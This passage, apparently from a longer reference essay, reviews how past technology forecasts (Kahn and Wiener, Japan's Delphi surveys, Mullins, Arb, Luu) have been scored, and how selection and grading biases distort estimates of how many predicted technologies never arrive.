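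Andy Hines, who runs the graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, independently rescored the hundred items because he was surprised that Albright's result was so low. His recount supports Albright's, with 49% judged to have clearly occurred by the end of the century and another 25% close. Counting the near misses would raise the score to 74%, so whether to count them matters far more than who does the judging. Hines also reports scores from forecasters who marked their own work, and who therefore had an obvious reason to be generous. He and his colleagues scored about 67% on their forecasts, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his.

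### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. A 45% success rate is low for forecasts made with that much confidence, though it would be respectable for a list of long shots.

Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. Another reading is that they agreed only that most items had a great likelihood, which might mean anything from 65% to 90%. He rejects it because they called the 25 less likely possibilities "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the first list was more likely than every item on the second, each of the hundred must have had a probability above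 83%.

Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic even on milder readings of their claim. They may have meant only that the first list was more likely on the whole, so that some of its items could have been below 83%. If they thought 90 of the items had at least an 83% chance, they should have expected at least 75 successes. If "great likelihood" meant only a 65% chance for those 90, they should still have expected at least 58.

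Ordinary people are also overconfident, though less so. Muehlhauser cites a review in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question were right 70% to 80% of the time. He cautions that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell how hard the forecasts were. He also notes that Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although much of the book reads as if they were.

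The second list did worse. Besides the three goals already named, its 25 items included suspended animation for years, automated highways and proof of extrasensory powers. If each had an even chance, 12 or 13 should have arrived by 2000, and at odds of 1 to 5, about four should have. None clearly had. The closest was the conception and nurturing of foetuses in a laboratory. Doctors had been fertilising human eggs outside the body since the 1970s, but the foetuses still grew in a womb.

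### A recount in 2026

The scores above stop at about 2000, and some of the missing inventions have arrived since. This reference's own count, below, covers 31 of the items from the list of 100 that Kay or Muehlhauser mentions. It leaves out new techniques for keeping physically fit, because the wording is so loose that Albright's judges disagreed widely about it. An item counts as having arrived if businesses or households somewhere use it routinely, so a demonstration or a few sales to enthusiasts are not enough.

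| Outcome by late 2026 | Items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived by 2000 | Lasers; business computers; cheap worldwide communication; satellite television; automated management and production; instant banking and credit systems; fax; cheap high-quality copying; pocket phones; widespread nuclear power; new aircraft, including giant or supersonic jets; high-performance fabrics | 12 |
| Arrived since 2000 | New power sources for ground transport; effective weight control; automated shops | 3 |
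| Still waiting | Short and long human hibernation; flying platforms; cheap road-free transport; travel between planets; cheap and effective missile defence; weather control; deep-sea mining; undersea colonies; controlled sleep; drugs that improve memory; programmed dreams; harmless overindulgence | 13 |
| Abandoned | Nuclear explosives for mining and excavation; new kinds of power station, such as magnetohydrodynamic ones; artificial moons | 3 |
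| Forbidden | None | 0 |

Twelve of the 31 items (39%) had arrived by 2000, a little below Albright's figure. The sample probably understates the full list's success rate, because Muehlhauser reported only the four best and four worst forecasts, and Kay was arguing that progress outside electronics had been slow. It still shows the same difference between fields. All eight items that depend mainly on computers or communications had arrived, but only four of the other 23 had.

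Several scores depend on judgement. Kay treated nuclear power and aircraft as disappointments, because most electricity still came from fossil fuels and a flight across the Atlantic took as long as it had in 1969. But reactors supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000, and jumbo jets were in service worldwide. He also thought clothes had hardly changed, but Kevlar and waterproof, breathable fabrics were on sale by the end of the 1970s.

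Two technologies that Kay listed as failures have arrived since 2000. One is effective weight control, which he wished the forecasters had been right about. In 2021 American regulators approved semaglutide, a weekly injection that reduces appetite, and patients in its main trial lost about 15% of their weight. Kay also wrote that most cars still had petrol engines. That remains true, but more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide in 2024 could run on a battery. The third late arrival is the shop without a cashier, which he said was feasible but unwanted.

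All three abandoned items had worked at least once. American engineers set off 27 nuclear explosions to test peaceful uses between 1961 and 1973, and Soviet engineers set off more than 100. Fallout, public opposition and poor economics ended both programmes. Magnetohydrodynamic generators produce electricity without a turbine by passing hot gas through a magnetic field. A Soviet pilot plant of this kind supplied power to Moscow's grid in the 1970s, but ordinary gas turbines improved and governments stopped funding the technology. In 1993 a Russian mirror in orbit swept a spot of light about five kilometres wide across Europe. Its successor failed to unfold in 1999, and the project ended.

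### How the ceiling on "never" falls

The share of items that have not arrived is the most that can turn out to be "never".

| Date of scoring | Arrived | Not arrived | Ceiling on "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12 of 31 | 19 | 61% |
| 2026 | 15 of 31 | 16 | 52% |

If a successful demonstration counts as arrival, the three abandoned items drop out and the ceiling for 2026 is 42%. The floor is still zero, because no well-established law or theorem rules out any of the 16. Some may already have been shown to be possible, since the fat-tailed dwarf lemur of Madagascar, a primate like us, hibernates for up to seven months a year.

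Three of the 19 items missing in 2000 (about 16%) arrived in the next 26 years. If the same share of the 55 items that failed Albright's test had arrived, or about nine items, the ceiling for the full list would have fallen from 55% to about 46%. At that rate, it would take about a century for half of the remaining items to arrive. Three arrivals are far too few to estimate the rate reliably, and judging one item differently would change it by a third.

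The slow rate of arrival could mean that all 19 inventions are merely late, or that some will never come. If four were late and the other 15 are impossible, three arrivals in 26 years would be unsurprising, and the ceiling would soon stop falling. If all 19 will come eventually, at the average pace since 2000, the record to date would look the same, and another 26 years might bring only two or three more arrivals.

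Vague wording makes the 13 waiting items even harder to classify. A permanent undersea colony would be easy to recognise, and none exists, probably because too few people want to live in one. But no test would settle when overindulgence had become harmless or sleep fully controlled, so two scorers could disagree about those items in 2100 as easily as today.

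## Japan's surveys since 1971 and other large collections of scored forecasts

The Japanese government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, whereas RAND and the Hudson Institute each compiled their lists once. Later Japanese panels have graded the earlier answers. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, calls Japan the only country with an unbroken series of this kind. Other researchers have since scored hundreds of forecasts from elsewhere. The success rates they report range from under 10% to over 80%, and much of the difference comes from the scoring rules.

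### How the Japanese surveys work

Japan's surveys use the Delphi method, like the RAND study, but with two rounds instead of four. The organisers send experts a list of topics, each a short statement of something that might happen in the next 30 years. The experts rate the importance of each topic and estimate when it will happen. They can also answer that it will not happen, an option that most surveys of AI researchers lack. The median date becomes the forecast.

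The RAND panels had about 15 members each, while Japan's first survey had 2,482 respondents and covered 644 topics. The fifth, in 1992, had 2,385 respondents and covered 1,149 topics. The 1992 respondents expected scientists to read all the DNA in human chromosomes by 2010, and scientists had largely done so by 2003. They also expected warnings of major earthquakes several days ahead by 2010 and a permanently staffed Moon base by 2015, but neither exists yet.

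About twenty years after each survey, panels of experts sort its topics into "realised", "partly realised" and "not realised". The middle grade applies in any of these cases:

- some parts of a topic have come true and others have not
- the wording gives no measurable standard, so the verdict is open to interpretation
- developers have met only part of the requirement

Panels have been generous in grading topics as partly realised. At the end of 2009 they marked 13 topics from 1992 as more than five years early, all of them partly realised. One was space tourism around the Earth, though only a handful of people had paid for a trip. Another was that human efforts would help balance the Earth's heat budget, although the planet was still warming.

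### Twenty years later

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* collects the first gradings of five surveys.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

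The percentages cover only the topics that the panels graded. The 1977 row comes from *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government body that now runs the surveys. The Institute's chart gives 63% as partly realised for the 1977 survey, but NISTEP's tables show that this figure includes the fully realised topics.

The share fully realised fell from 28% to 10%, while the share at least partly realised stayed between 63% and 71%. The Institute points out that later surveys had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which panels find hard to judge and often mark as partly realised. The later topics also had more distant dates, with short-term forecasts falling from about 24% of topics in 1971 to 2% in 1992. The fall in the share fully realised is therefore weak evidence that Japanese experts became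 worse at forecasting.

When panels regraded all five surveys around 2009, they judged about 70% of the topics to be at least partly realised. Yokoo adds that the share fully realised rises over time, but the unrealised 30% does not shrink. She suggests that those topics may be impossible to achieve within a few decades, or may have become obsolete.

We would expect the share of unrealised topics to stop shrinking if some technologies never arrive. But the oldest topics were less than 40 years old in 2009, and some may never count as realised because expectations rise with the technology. In 1971 respondents expected a comprehensive traffic control system for big cities by 1983. Respondents in 1992 expected one by 2003, and by 2009 the topic had become a set of narrower goals such as automatic driving on expressways.

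### The 114 topics left out

NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* describes the first grading, which covered 530 of the 644 topics from 1971. The panels graded the topics whose forecast dates had passed by 1991, and those with later dates only if they had already come true. A topic expected in 1998 could therefore count as a success but not as a failure.

The 114 topics left out must have been unrealised, because the rule would otherwise have included them. Of the 530 graded topics, 64%, or about 339, were at least partly realised. That is 53% of all 644 topics.

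| Grade | Share of the 530 graded | Share of all 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully realised | 28% | 23% |
| Partly realised | 36% | 30% |
| Not realised | 36% | 47% |

The 1996 grading confirms this reading. The panels graded 588 of the 644 topics and found 212 unrealised. NISTEP's results by forecast date, which cover the whole list, imply 268 unrealised topics, which is the 212 plus the 56 that the panels did not grade.

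The 53% figure is too harsh on the forecasters, because a topic expected in 1998 was not a wrong forecast in 1991. A fair correction also drops the early successes. The 1996 grading had only about 20 of these, and removing them lowers the success rate from 64% to about 63%.

However, the whole list is the right basis for an upper limit on the share of topics that never arrive. Of all the topics, 47% had not arrived in 1991 and 42% had not in 1996. Nearly all of the improvement came from the vague middle grade, "partly realised", which rose from about 191 topics to 225, while the number fully realised rose only from about 148 to 151.

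### Which fields did best

The 1996 grading gives comparable figures for five fields in the first two surveys.

| Field | 1971: fully realised | 1971: at least partly | 1977: fully realised | 1977: at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 19% | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| Information | 34% | 65% | 42% | 64% |
| Space | 35% | 57% | 44% | 94% |
| Transport | 10% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Energy | 13% | 25% | 14% | 24% |

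Computing did well, as it did on Kahn and Wiener's list. Medicine scored highest overall in 1971 only because of partial credit. Energy and transport did badly, which fits J. Storrs Hall's observation that predictions needing a lot of energy tended to fail. Space scored well despite needing a lot of energy, but the rule for choosing which topics to grade raised its score more than any other field's. Panels graded only 18 of the 32 space topics in the 1977 survey and found 17 at least partly realised. Counting all 32 lowers the rate from 94% to 53%.

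NISTEP blames the poor result for energy partly on timing. The organisers wrote the 1977 topics soon after the oil crisis, when interest in substitutes for oil was high. Oil prices later settled, and substitutes such as liquefied coal were too expensive.

### Dates and "never" votes

The forecast dates put the topics in roughly the right order. This table shows the share of topics in the complete lists that were at least partly realised by 1996.

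| Forecast date | 1971 survey | 1977 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1985 | 77% | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 59% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 35% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 26% | 30% |
| 2001 or later | 22% | 18% |
| Any date, but at least 30% answered "will not be realised" | 19% | 10% |

Part of this pattern is automatic, because a topic due in 1980 could come true up to 16 years late and still count as realised by 1996. Even so, the forecast dates were generally too early. Only 9% of the 1971 topics due between 1991 and 1995 were fully realised by 1996. Respondents in 1977 did better than those in 1971 for every target period up to 2000, which suggests that the extra years of knowledge helped.

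The last row is the best evidence so far on whether experts can tell what will never happen. In 1971, at least 30% of respondents answered "will not be realised" for each of 72 topics. After 25 years, 81% of those topics remained unrealised, compared with 42% of the whole list. These answers were informative, but hardly more so than a forecast of a distant date, since 78% of the topics forecast for 2001 or later were also unrealised. The 72 topics included only about 58 of the 268 that remained unrealised.

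Nobody has measured how late the delayed technologies arrived. Yokoo explains that panels did not compare forecast and actual dates because it is often hard to determine the year something was realised.

Medians can also hide the people who turn out to be right. In the sixth survey, the median forecast for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. The organisers had collected the answers just before scientists announced in February 1997 that they had already cloned Dolly the sheep this way.

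### Why topics failed

The panels gave five kinds of reason for failure: technical difficulty, cost, social obstacles, lack of need, and the arrival of an alternative. Technical difficulty was the most common by far. It accounted for more than three quarters of the failures in medicine, while cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction, space and the sea.

| Reason | Unrealised topic | Year of survey | Expected |
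|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | A vaccine against HIV | 1992 | 2003 |
| Cost | Profitable mining of deep-sea minerals | 1992 | 2006 |
| Social obstacle | Disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 1992 | 2009 |
| Alternative | A worldwide ISDN network, a digital telephone system | 1992 | 2004 |
| Lack of need | Programming computers by voice | 1977 | 1996 |

A forecast that failed for technical reasons may only be late. Respondents in 1977 expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading. Respondents in 2009 expected a technique by 2023 and general use by 2032. The expected date slipped by at least 0.9 years for each year that passed, about as fast as the date for ITER's first experiments, though nobody has shown the goal to be impossible.

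The worldwide ISDN network is a better candidate for a technology that will never arrive. It is physically possible, but it will probably never exist because the internet does the same job and nobody has a reason to build it now. With solar cells, too, the goal was met by a different technology from the one the experts named. From 1987 the surveys listed large cells made of amorphous silicon, a cheap form without a regular crystal structure, that convert more than 20% of sunlight. The expert panels still marked this unrealised in 2009. Ordinary solar panels now exceed 20%, but they use crystalline silicon.

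Lack of need is less likely to be permanent. Panels marked one topic as unwanted in 2009, but it has arguably arrived, because programmers can now dictate instructions to an AI system that writes the code.

### The evaluation of 2023

NISTEP later commissioned a new grading of the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes the method. Researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports. They then sent the topics they could not settle to NISTEP's network of experts, and experienced forecasters made the final judgements. NISTEP published the evaluation in August 2023 as Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*.

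Again, about 70% of the topics had been at least partly realised, but the 1,596 topics were not a fair sample of the three surveys. They included 147 from 1992 that an earlier panel had already marked as unrealised. The success rate for the other 1,449 would be between about 67%, if all 147 had since come true, and about 77%, if none had.

### Mullins's study of long-term forecasts

Open Philanthropy commissioned a stricter test from Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), she examined 16 documents from the 1960s to 2000, including the RAND study and Kahn and Wiener's book. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Her team found 761 forecasts clear enough to check and established the outcomes of 435.

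A forecast counted as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003, so an event in 1995 counted as a failure. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

| Group | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
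| Computer and mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion, nearly all from RAND | 61 | 16% |
| Technology, by any method | 128 | 37% |

Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten years ahead, succeeding 36% of the time compared with 34%. This is less surprising because longer forecasts were allowed larger errors. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast could miss by nine.

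Mullins's data don't support her conclusion that every method does better than a random guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time once she removed extreme cases. She tested only whether any method was significantly worse than guessing, so the most her results show is that expert opinion may be no worse.

She also concludes that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But she could measure the error only for events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423 forecasts left after she removed the extreme cases. The other 187 either had not happened or predicted that something would continue, so her team had not looked for a date. If about half of the 236 and nearly all of the 187 named too early a date, about 70% of all the forecasts would be too early.

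Counting the extreme cases, 22 of the 61 developments the experts forecast had happened by 2018, so at most 64% will never happen. That limit is higher than for the Japanese lists, but a panel that gave partial credit would probably have lowered it considerably.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Open Philanthropy asked a small consultancy, Arb Research, to score the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, which reduces the risk of picking people because their forecasts came true. Arb used only their non-fiction. It searched 475 files, about a third of what the three had published, and rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

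Of their predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Asimov's successes were more impressive because many were detailed and far from obvious. Some of Heinlein's were very easy, such as his prediction that nobody would travel in time. He also made conflicting predictions about the common cold, that people would still be looking for a cure and that medicine would have conquered it, so one of them had to be right.

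Arb did not record how confident the writers were, so these rates cannot be compared with Kahn and Wiener's claim to be nearly certain of their first list. There is also no agreed figure for a good hit rate, because what counts as good depends on how hard the predictions were.

### Luu's futurists

The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by their results. Most had made too few predictions, or predictions too vague, to score. He gave the other three scores of 10% for the business writer Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku, based on roughly the first half of one of Kaku's books.

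Kurzweil's score depends heavily on the marking. A widely repeated claim gives him 86% by counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". He claims 78% elsewhere, which matches the 115 alone. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that an article cited for the 86% and judged 7% of the predictions correct.

Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy is one of the clearest misses. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu puts the actual rise at the time at about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for gains of more than a year annually to 2029. The predicted date had moved back 18 years in 15 years, and if it kept moving at that rate, it would never arrive.

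Luu blames the futurists' errors mainly on shallow knowledge, failure to study their own mistakes, and extending exponential trends indefinitely. For contrast, he scored the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right, or seven or eight if roughly right ones count. This comparison is weaker evidence because Luu chose the better forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well, and because Yegge was writing mostly about the next five to ten years in his own field.

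### Why the scores differ

| Collection | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1971 survey, 530 topics | At least partly realised about 20 years later | 64% |
| Japan, 1971 survey, 530 topics | Fully realised about 20 years later | 28% |
| Mullins, 435 forecasts | Happened close to the forecast date | 35% |
| Asimov, scored by Arb | Came true | About 50% |
| Heinlein, scored by Arb | Came true | About 35% |
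| Kurzweil, generous scoring | Correct or nearly so | 86% |
| Kurzweil, scored by Luu | Correct as written | 7% |

Partial credit makes the largest measurable difference within a single collection. It more than doubles Japan's rate and accounts for much of the gap between Yegge's two scores. The treatment of dates also matters. Mullins counted a forecast as wrong if the event came early, while the Japanese panels gave credit for anything that had happened by the day of grading.

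The choice of predictions also affects the scores. Japanese committees included routine improvements in farming, medicine and industry, which a popular author would leave out as boring. Futurists sell books by predicting dramatic changes, which are less likely to happen by any given date.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who is on Luu's list, had won all 23 of his bets. He mostly bet against other people's bold claims. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. His record shows that he is good at choosing bets, but as Luu notes, his method would never predict a big change until it was already very likely.

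## What the cases share, and how the choice of cases changes the count

Caplan won his bets by choosing them carefully, and a forecaster can get almost any base rate from the history of technology by choosing cases carefully. The table below compares 13 well-known cases. An existence proof counts only if it existed before people began work on the technology. A technology counts as working if somebody has demonstrated it once, and as in wide use if many businesses or households use it routinely.

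| Case | Existence proof | Physical prohibition | Effort | Demand | Main substitute | Legal barriers | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds | None | Small teams, intermittent | Strong | Trains and ships | None | Worked 1903; wide use |
| Nuclear reactor | None | None | Very large, brief | Strong | Coal and gas | Licensing; bans in some countries | Worked 1942; wide use |
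| Champion-beating chess program | Human players | None | Small, 40 years | Modest | Human opponents | None | Worked 1997; wide use |
| Fluent machine translation | Human translators | None | Moderate; cut in 1966 | Strong | Human translators | None | Worked 2016; wide use |
| Videophone | None | None | One company, intermittent | Weak, later strong | Telephone | None | Worked 1930; wide use by 2021 |
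| Household flying car | None | None | Small, intermittent | Weak at its price | Car and motorway | Pilot licence; certification | Worked 1936; no wide use |
| Supersonic airliner | Military jets | None | Large, then stopped | Weak at its price | Slower jets | Bans over land | Sold 1976; abandoned 2003 |
| Gold from lead | None | On chemical methods only | Small, for centuries | Strong | Mining | None | Worked by 2004; no use |
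| Fusion power station | The Sun, weakly | None | Large, 70 years | Uncertain at its price | Gas, wind and solar | Minor | Still waiting |
| Room-temperature superconductor | None | None known | Moderate, continuous | Strong | Copper; cooled superconductors | None | Still waiting |
| Cold fusion | None | Not strict | Small since the 1990s | Strong | Other power sources | None | Still waiting |
| Human cloning | Cloned sheep and monkeys | None | Almost none | Weak | Fertility treatment | Bans in many countries | Still waiting |
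| Perpetual motion | None | On every method | Small, for centuries | Strong | Engines with fuel | None | Never |

Eight of the 13 technologies worked, and five of those are in wide use. Perpetual motion is the only one that will certainly never work. If the 13 were a random sample, one such case would be consistent with a true share of technologies that never work anywhere from under 1% to 36%. But people remember these cases because of how they turned out, so the true share could lie outside that range.

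### Which features separate the outcomes

| Feature | Worked, with the feature | Worked, without it | Wide use, with the feature | Wide use, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical prohibition on every method | 0 of 1 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 12 |
| Existence proof | 4 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Large effort | 2 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 10 |
| Serious legal barrier | 3 of 4 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 9 |
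| Computing or communication | 3 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |

If physics rules out every method, a technology can't work, but that explains only one of the five cases that have not worked. An existence proof makes surprisingly little difference, because it doesn't show that people can build a working version or will try to. Fusion is harder to achieve in a power station than in the Sun, and hardly anyone has tried to clone a human being. The small gap in the table also depends on counting a fighter jet as an existence proof for an airliner. If the two are too different, the figures become 3 of 5 and 5 of 8, and the gap almost disappears.

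The amount of effort also does not distinguish the technologies that arrived from those that did not. Two bicycle makers built a working powered airplane, while governments have spent seventy years on fusion. Effort does affect how to interpret a long wait, because seventy years of well-funded work without a power station is more informative than seventy years in which nobody tried.

Law may have prevented human cloning, but it did not stop the other three technologies with serious legal barriers from working. The effect of a law is also hard to separate from the effect of the danger that prompted it. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a review of Hall's book, Seliger (2020) suggests that regulators may have held flying cars back because flying is difficult and dangerous.

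I left substitutes out of the second table because all 13 technologies had one. I left out demand because we know how strong it was mainly from whether people bought the product. Evidence from before a launch is much less reliable, as the reservations for the Boeing 2707 and AT&T's forecasts for the Picturephone showed.

Demand for a technology also changes. In *Verborgene Flops* (2021), the historian Bauer describes how the American arms manufacturer Raytheon put a microwave oven on the market in 1947. It was the size of a refrigerator and cost $2,000. A few large kitchens bought it, and Raytheon stopped making it some years later. Japanese companies worked from the 1960s on making the oven smaller and cheaper, and it became a success in the 1980s, when many more people lived alone. Bauer concludes that an innovation can be called a failure only for a particular period and place. A scorer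 who wrote "no demand" in 1955 would have described Raytheon's oven correctly, but the score would not have held for microwave ovens in general.

Whether a case belongs to computing and communication best separates the cases in wide use from the rest. Five of the 13 cases are in wide use, including all three from computing and communication. A random pick of five would include all three only 3.5% of the time. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because I chose the cases knowing their outcomes. The forecast lists are better evidence, since their items were chosen in advance, and computing did well on them too.

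The physicist Jim Kakalios gives a reason in Big Think's *What Science Fiction Got Wrong*. Writers in the 1950s expected a revolution in energy and got one in information. Unless engineers turn to nuclear reactions, the energy they can get from a fuel depends on the bonds between its atoms, which they can't change. Computers started much further from their physical limits. But the lists show only that computing forecasts came true sooner, not that more of the others will never come true.

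### Sources that make "never" look too rare

Collections of wrong predictions include an expert only if the expert was wrong. Quartz, a business news site, lists an IBM chairman who saw a world market for perhaps five computers, a Decca executive who turned down the Beatles, and Lord Kelvin on flying machines. John Desaguliers, who was right about perpetual motion, would be left out. The compilers also don't always check the quotations, and the Kelvin line is unsourced. The technology columnist David Pogue found no evidence that Bill Gates ever said that 640K of computer memory ought to be enough for anybody, which may be the most quoted bad prediction about technology. Pogue included his own 2006 prediction that Apple would "probably never" make a phone, which Apple announced within months.

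Expert surveys favour goals that already look close. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel only for inventions that seemed feasible, so a panellist who thought something impossible had no reason to name it. The typical forecast was about 25 years ahead on that panel and 10 on the weapons panel. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that such a study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what people could extrapolate from the present.

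Lists of this kind can have a high success rate. According to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), the historian Jill Lepore reviewed a 1968 volume of expert predictions about 2018. She concluded that inventors had built most of the machines the experts expected, though most had wildly different consequences from those predicted. The success rate of such a list is probably too high to apply to a more speculative goal.

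Failed ideas also leave fewer records than successful ones. Bauer writes that most innovations fail and are soon forgotten. He adds that companies have little interest in opening their archives to people who study failures. One of his examples is the Itera, a plastic bicycle that some Volvo engineers developed in their spare time. It went on sale in 1982 and was sturdy and comfortable, but buyers found it clumsy and old-fashioned.

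In 1959 Howard Mumford Jones urged historians of technology to pay more attention to failure. Bauer (2013), in *Failed innovations*, reports that the subject remained marginal for most of the next five decades. Coopersmith, in *The Elephant in the Room*, also criticizes historians for focusing on success. Even Bauer's failures were products that worked and reached the market. Ideas that never worked probably leave less evidence, yet they matter most for estimating how often predicted technologies never arrive.

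Vague wording also hides failures, because it lets a lenient grader count almost any forecast as correct. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, lists imprecise wording first among the reasons old forecasts are hard to learn from. One of his examples is RAND's forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. RAND didn't define how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

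In 1949 Robert Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door and "It's yours when you pay for it". Some readers take this as a promise of cheap tickets, which would make it wrong. Others think he meant that only the money was missing, which may have been true. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers judged slightly more than 10% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions impossible to decide. Counting those as correct rather than wrong raises his success rate by about ten percentage points.

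### Sources that make it look too common

People remember predictions of flying cars and jetpacks because they did not come true, while predictions that did come true get less notice. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* mentions Daniel Wilson's book *Where's My Jetpack?* and a Smithsonian travelling exhibition called Yesterday's Tomorrows. RealClearBooks' *Waiting for the Future* (2021) points out that the science-fiction writers who promised such things also imagined powerful pocket phones, a global library and self-driving cars.

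*The Wonderful Future that Never Was*, Gregory Benford's collection of old predictions from the magazine Popular Mechanics, includes some that did come true. Turchin writes in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* that some of the magazine's forecasts, such as a personal helicopter predicted in 1951, failed spectacularly and others succeeded just as spectacularly. Wang, in *Technological predictions*, enjoyed seeing which ones had come true.

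Books about failure can also mix different kinds of failure. According to Physics World's *exercising caution in the face of techno optimism*, Vaclav Smil's history of hype and failure covers inventions that caused problems, inventions that fell short of their promise, and inventions that nobody has yet achieved. Only the last group could count as technologies that never arrived, so a reader who counts every chapter will greatly overestimate their share.

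Technologies that arrive also drop off later lists because people stop predicting them, as happened with video calls but not fusion power. Disney had a similar problem with Tomorrowland, the part of its theme parks about the future. According to Scientific American, real technology kept overtaking the original exhibits until the designers gave up and settled for nostalgia.

Anyone who pools several lists therefore counts the overdue technologies repeatedly. Suppose ten successive lists each contain fusion and nine technologies that appear on no other list, and everything except fusion arrives. Fusion makes up ten of the 100 pooled entries, so the failure rate appears to be 10%. But the lists contain only 91 different technologies, and only one of those, or about 1%, has not arrived.

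Recent lists have also had less time to come true. Suppose that every item on a list will eventually arrive, with the same chance each year and an average wait of 30 years. After 10 years 72% of the items would still be missing, after 30 years 37%, and after 60 years 14%. Comparing a list from 2016 with one from 1966 without allowing for this would suggest that forecasters had become much worse.

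### A thousand predicted technologies

Suppose people predicted 1,000 technologies fifty years ago and we somehow know what will happen to each. Of these, 600 have arrived, 300 will arrive later and 100 never will, so the true share of "never" is 10%. Suppose experts also called 150 of the 1,000 impossible. They were right about 60 of them and wrong about 90, of which 60 have already arrived and 30 are late. The same thousand look very different in three kinds of source:

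1. A book of wrong quotations prints the 60 cases in which experts said "impossible" and the technology arrived. Its readers see no failures at all. They can't tell that 40% of the experts' "impossible" verdicts were correct.
2. A "where is my jetpack" writer picks 40 of the 400 technologies that have not arrived. If the choice is otherwise random, about 10 will never come and 30 are late. Readers see 100% failure.
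3. An expert survey leaves out the 150 that experts called impossible and favours whatever looks near. Suppose it lists half of the remaining 540 that have arrived, a third of the 270 late ones and a quarter of the 40 that will never come. That makes 270, 90 and 10 items.

| Source | Items | Arrived | Late | Never | Share missing today | True share of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 40% | 10% |
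| Book of wrong quotations | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| "Where is my jetpack" list | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 100% | 25% |
| Expert survey | 370 | 270 | 90 | 10 | 27% | 3% |

The survey looks like the most reasonable of the three, but its result barely depends on how many technologies are impossible. Keep all the other proportions and change only the share of "never" among the original thousand:

| True share of "never" in the thousand | Share missing from the survey's list |
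|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 25% | 31% |

Lenient grading matters far more. If graders give credit for half of the missing items, the missing share falls from 27% to 14%. A scorer who found 27% missing could not tell from that number whether every predicted technology eventually arrives or a quarter never do.

These proportions are invented. A survey that asked about both unlikely and promising ideas would be more informative. The Japanese surveys came closer to this by letting respondents answer "will not be realised", but a committee had still chosen the topics.

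### Building a better reference class

A researcher can reduce these effects by following a few rules:

1. Take the predictions from documents written before anyone knew the outcomes, and score either every item or a random sample.
2. Write an arrival criterion for each item before looking up what happened to it.
3. Have several people grade each item independently, and publish how often they disagree.
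4. Count each technology once, however many lists mention it.
5. Report items that are still waiting separately from those known to be impossible, and group the results by the age of the forecast.
6. Record how much work people did on each missing item and why they stopped.

Nobody has applied all of these rules to a large collection. Albright's scoring of Kahn and Wiener's list came close, but the items had no stated criteria. Luu acknowledged that adding forecasters from memory to his fixed list could introduce several biases.

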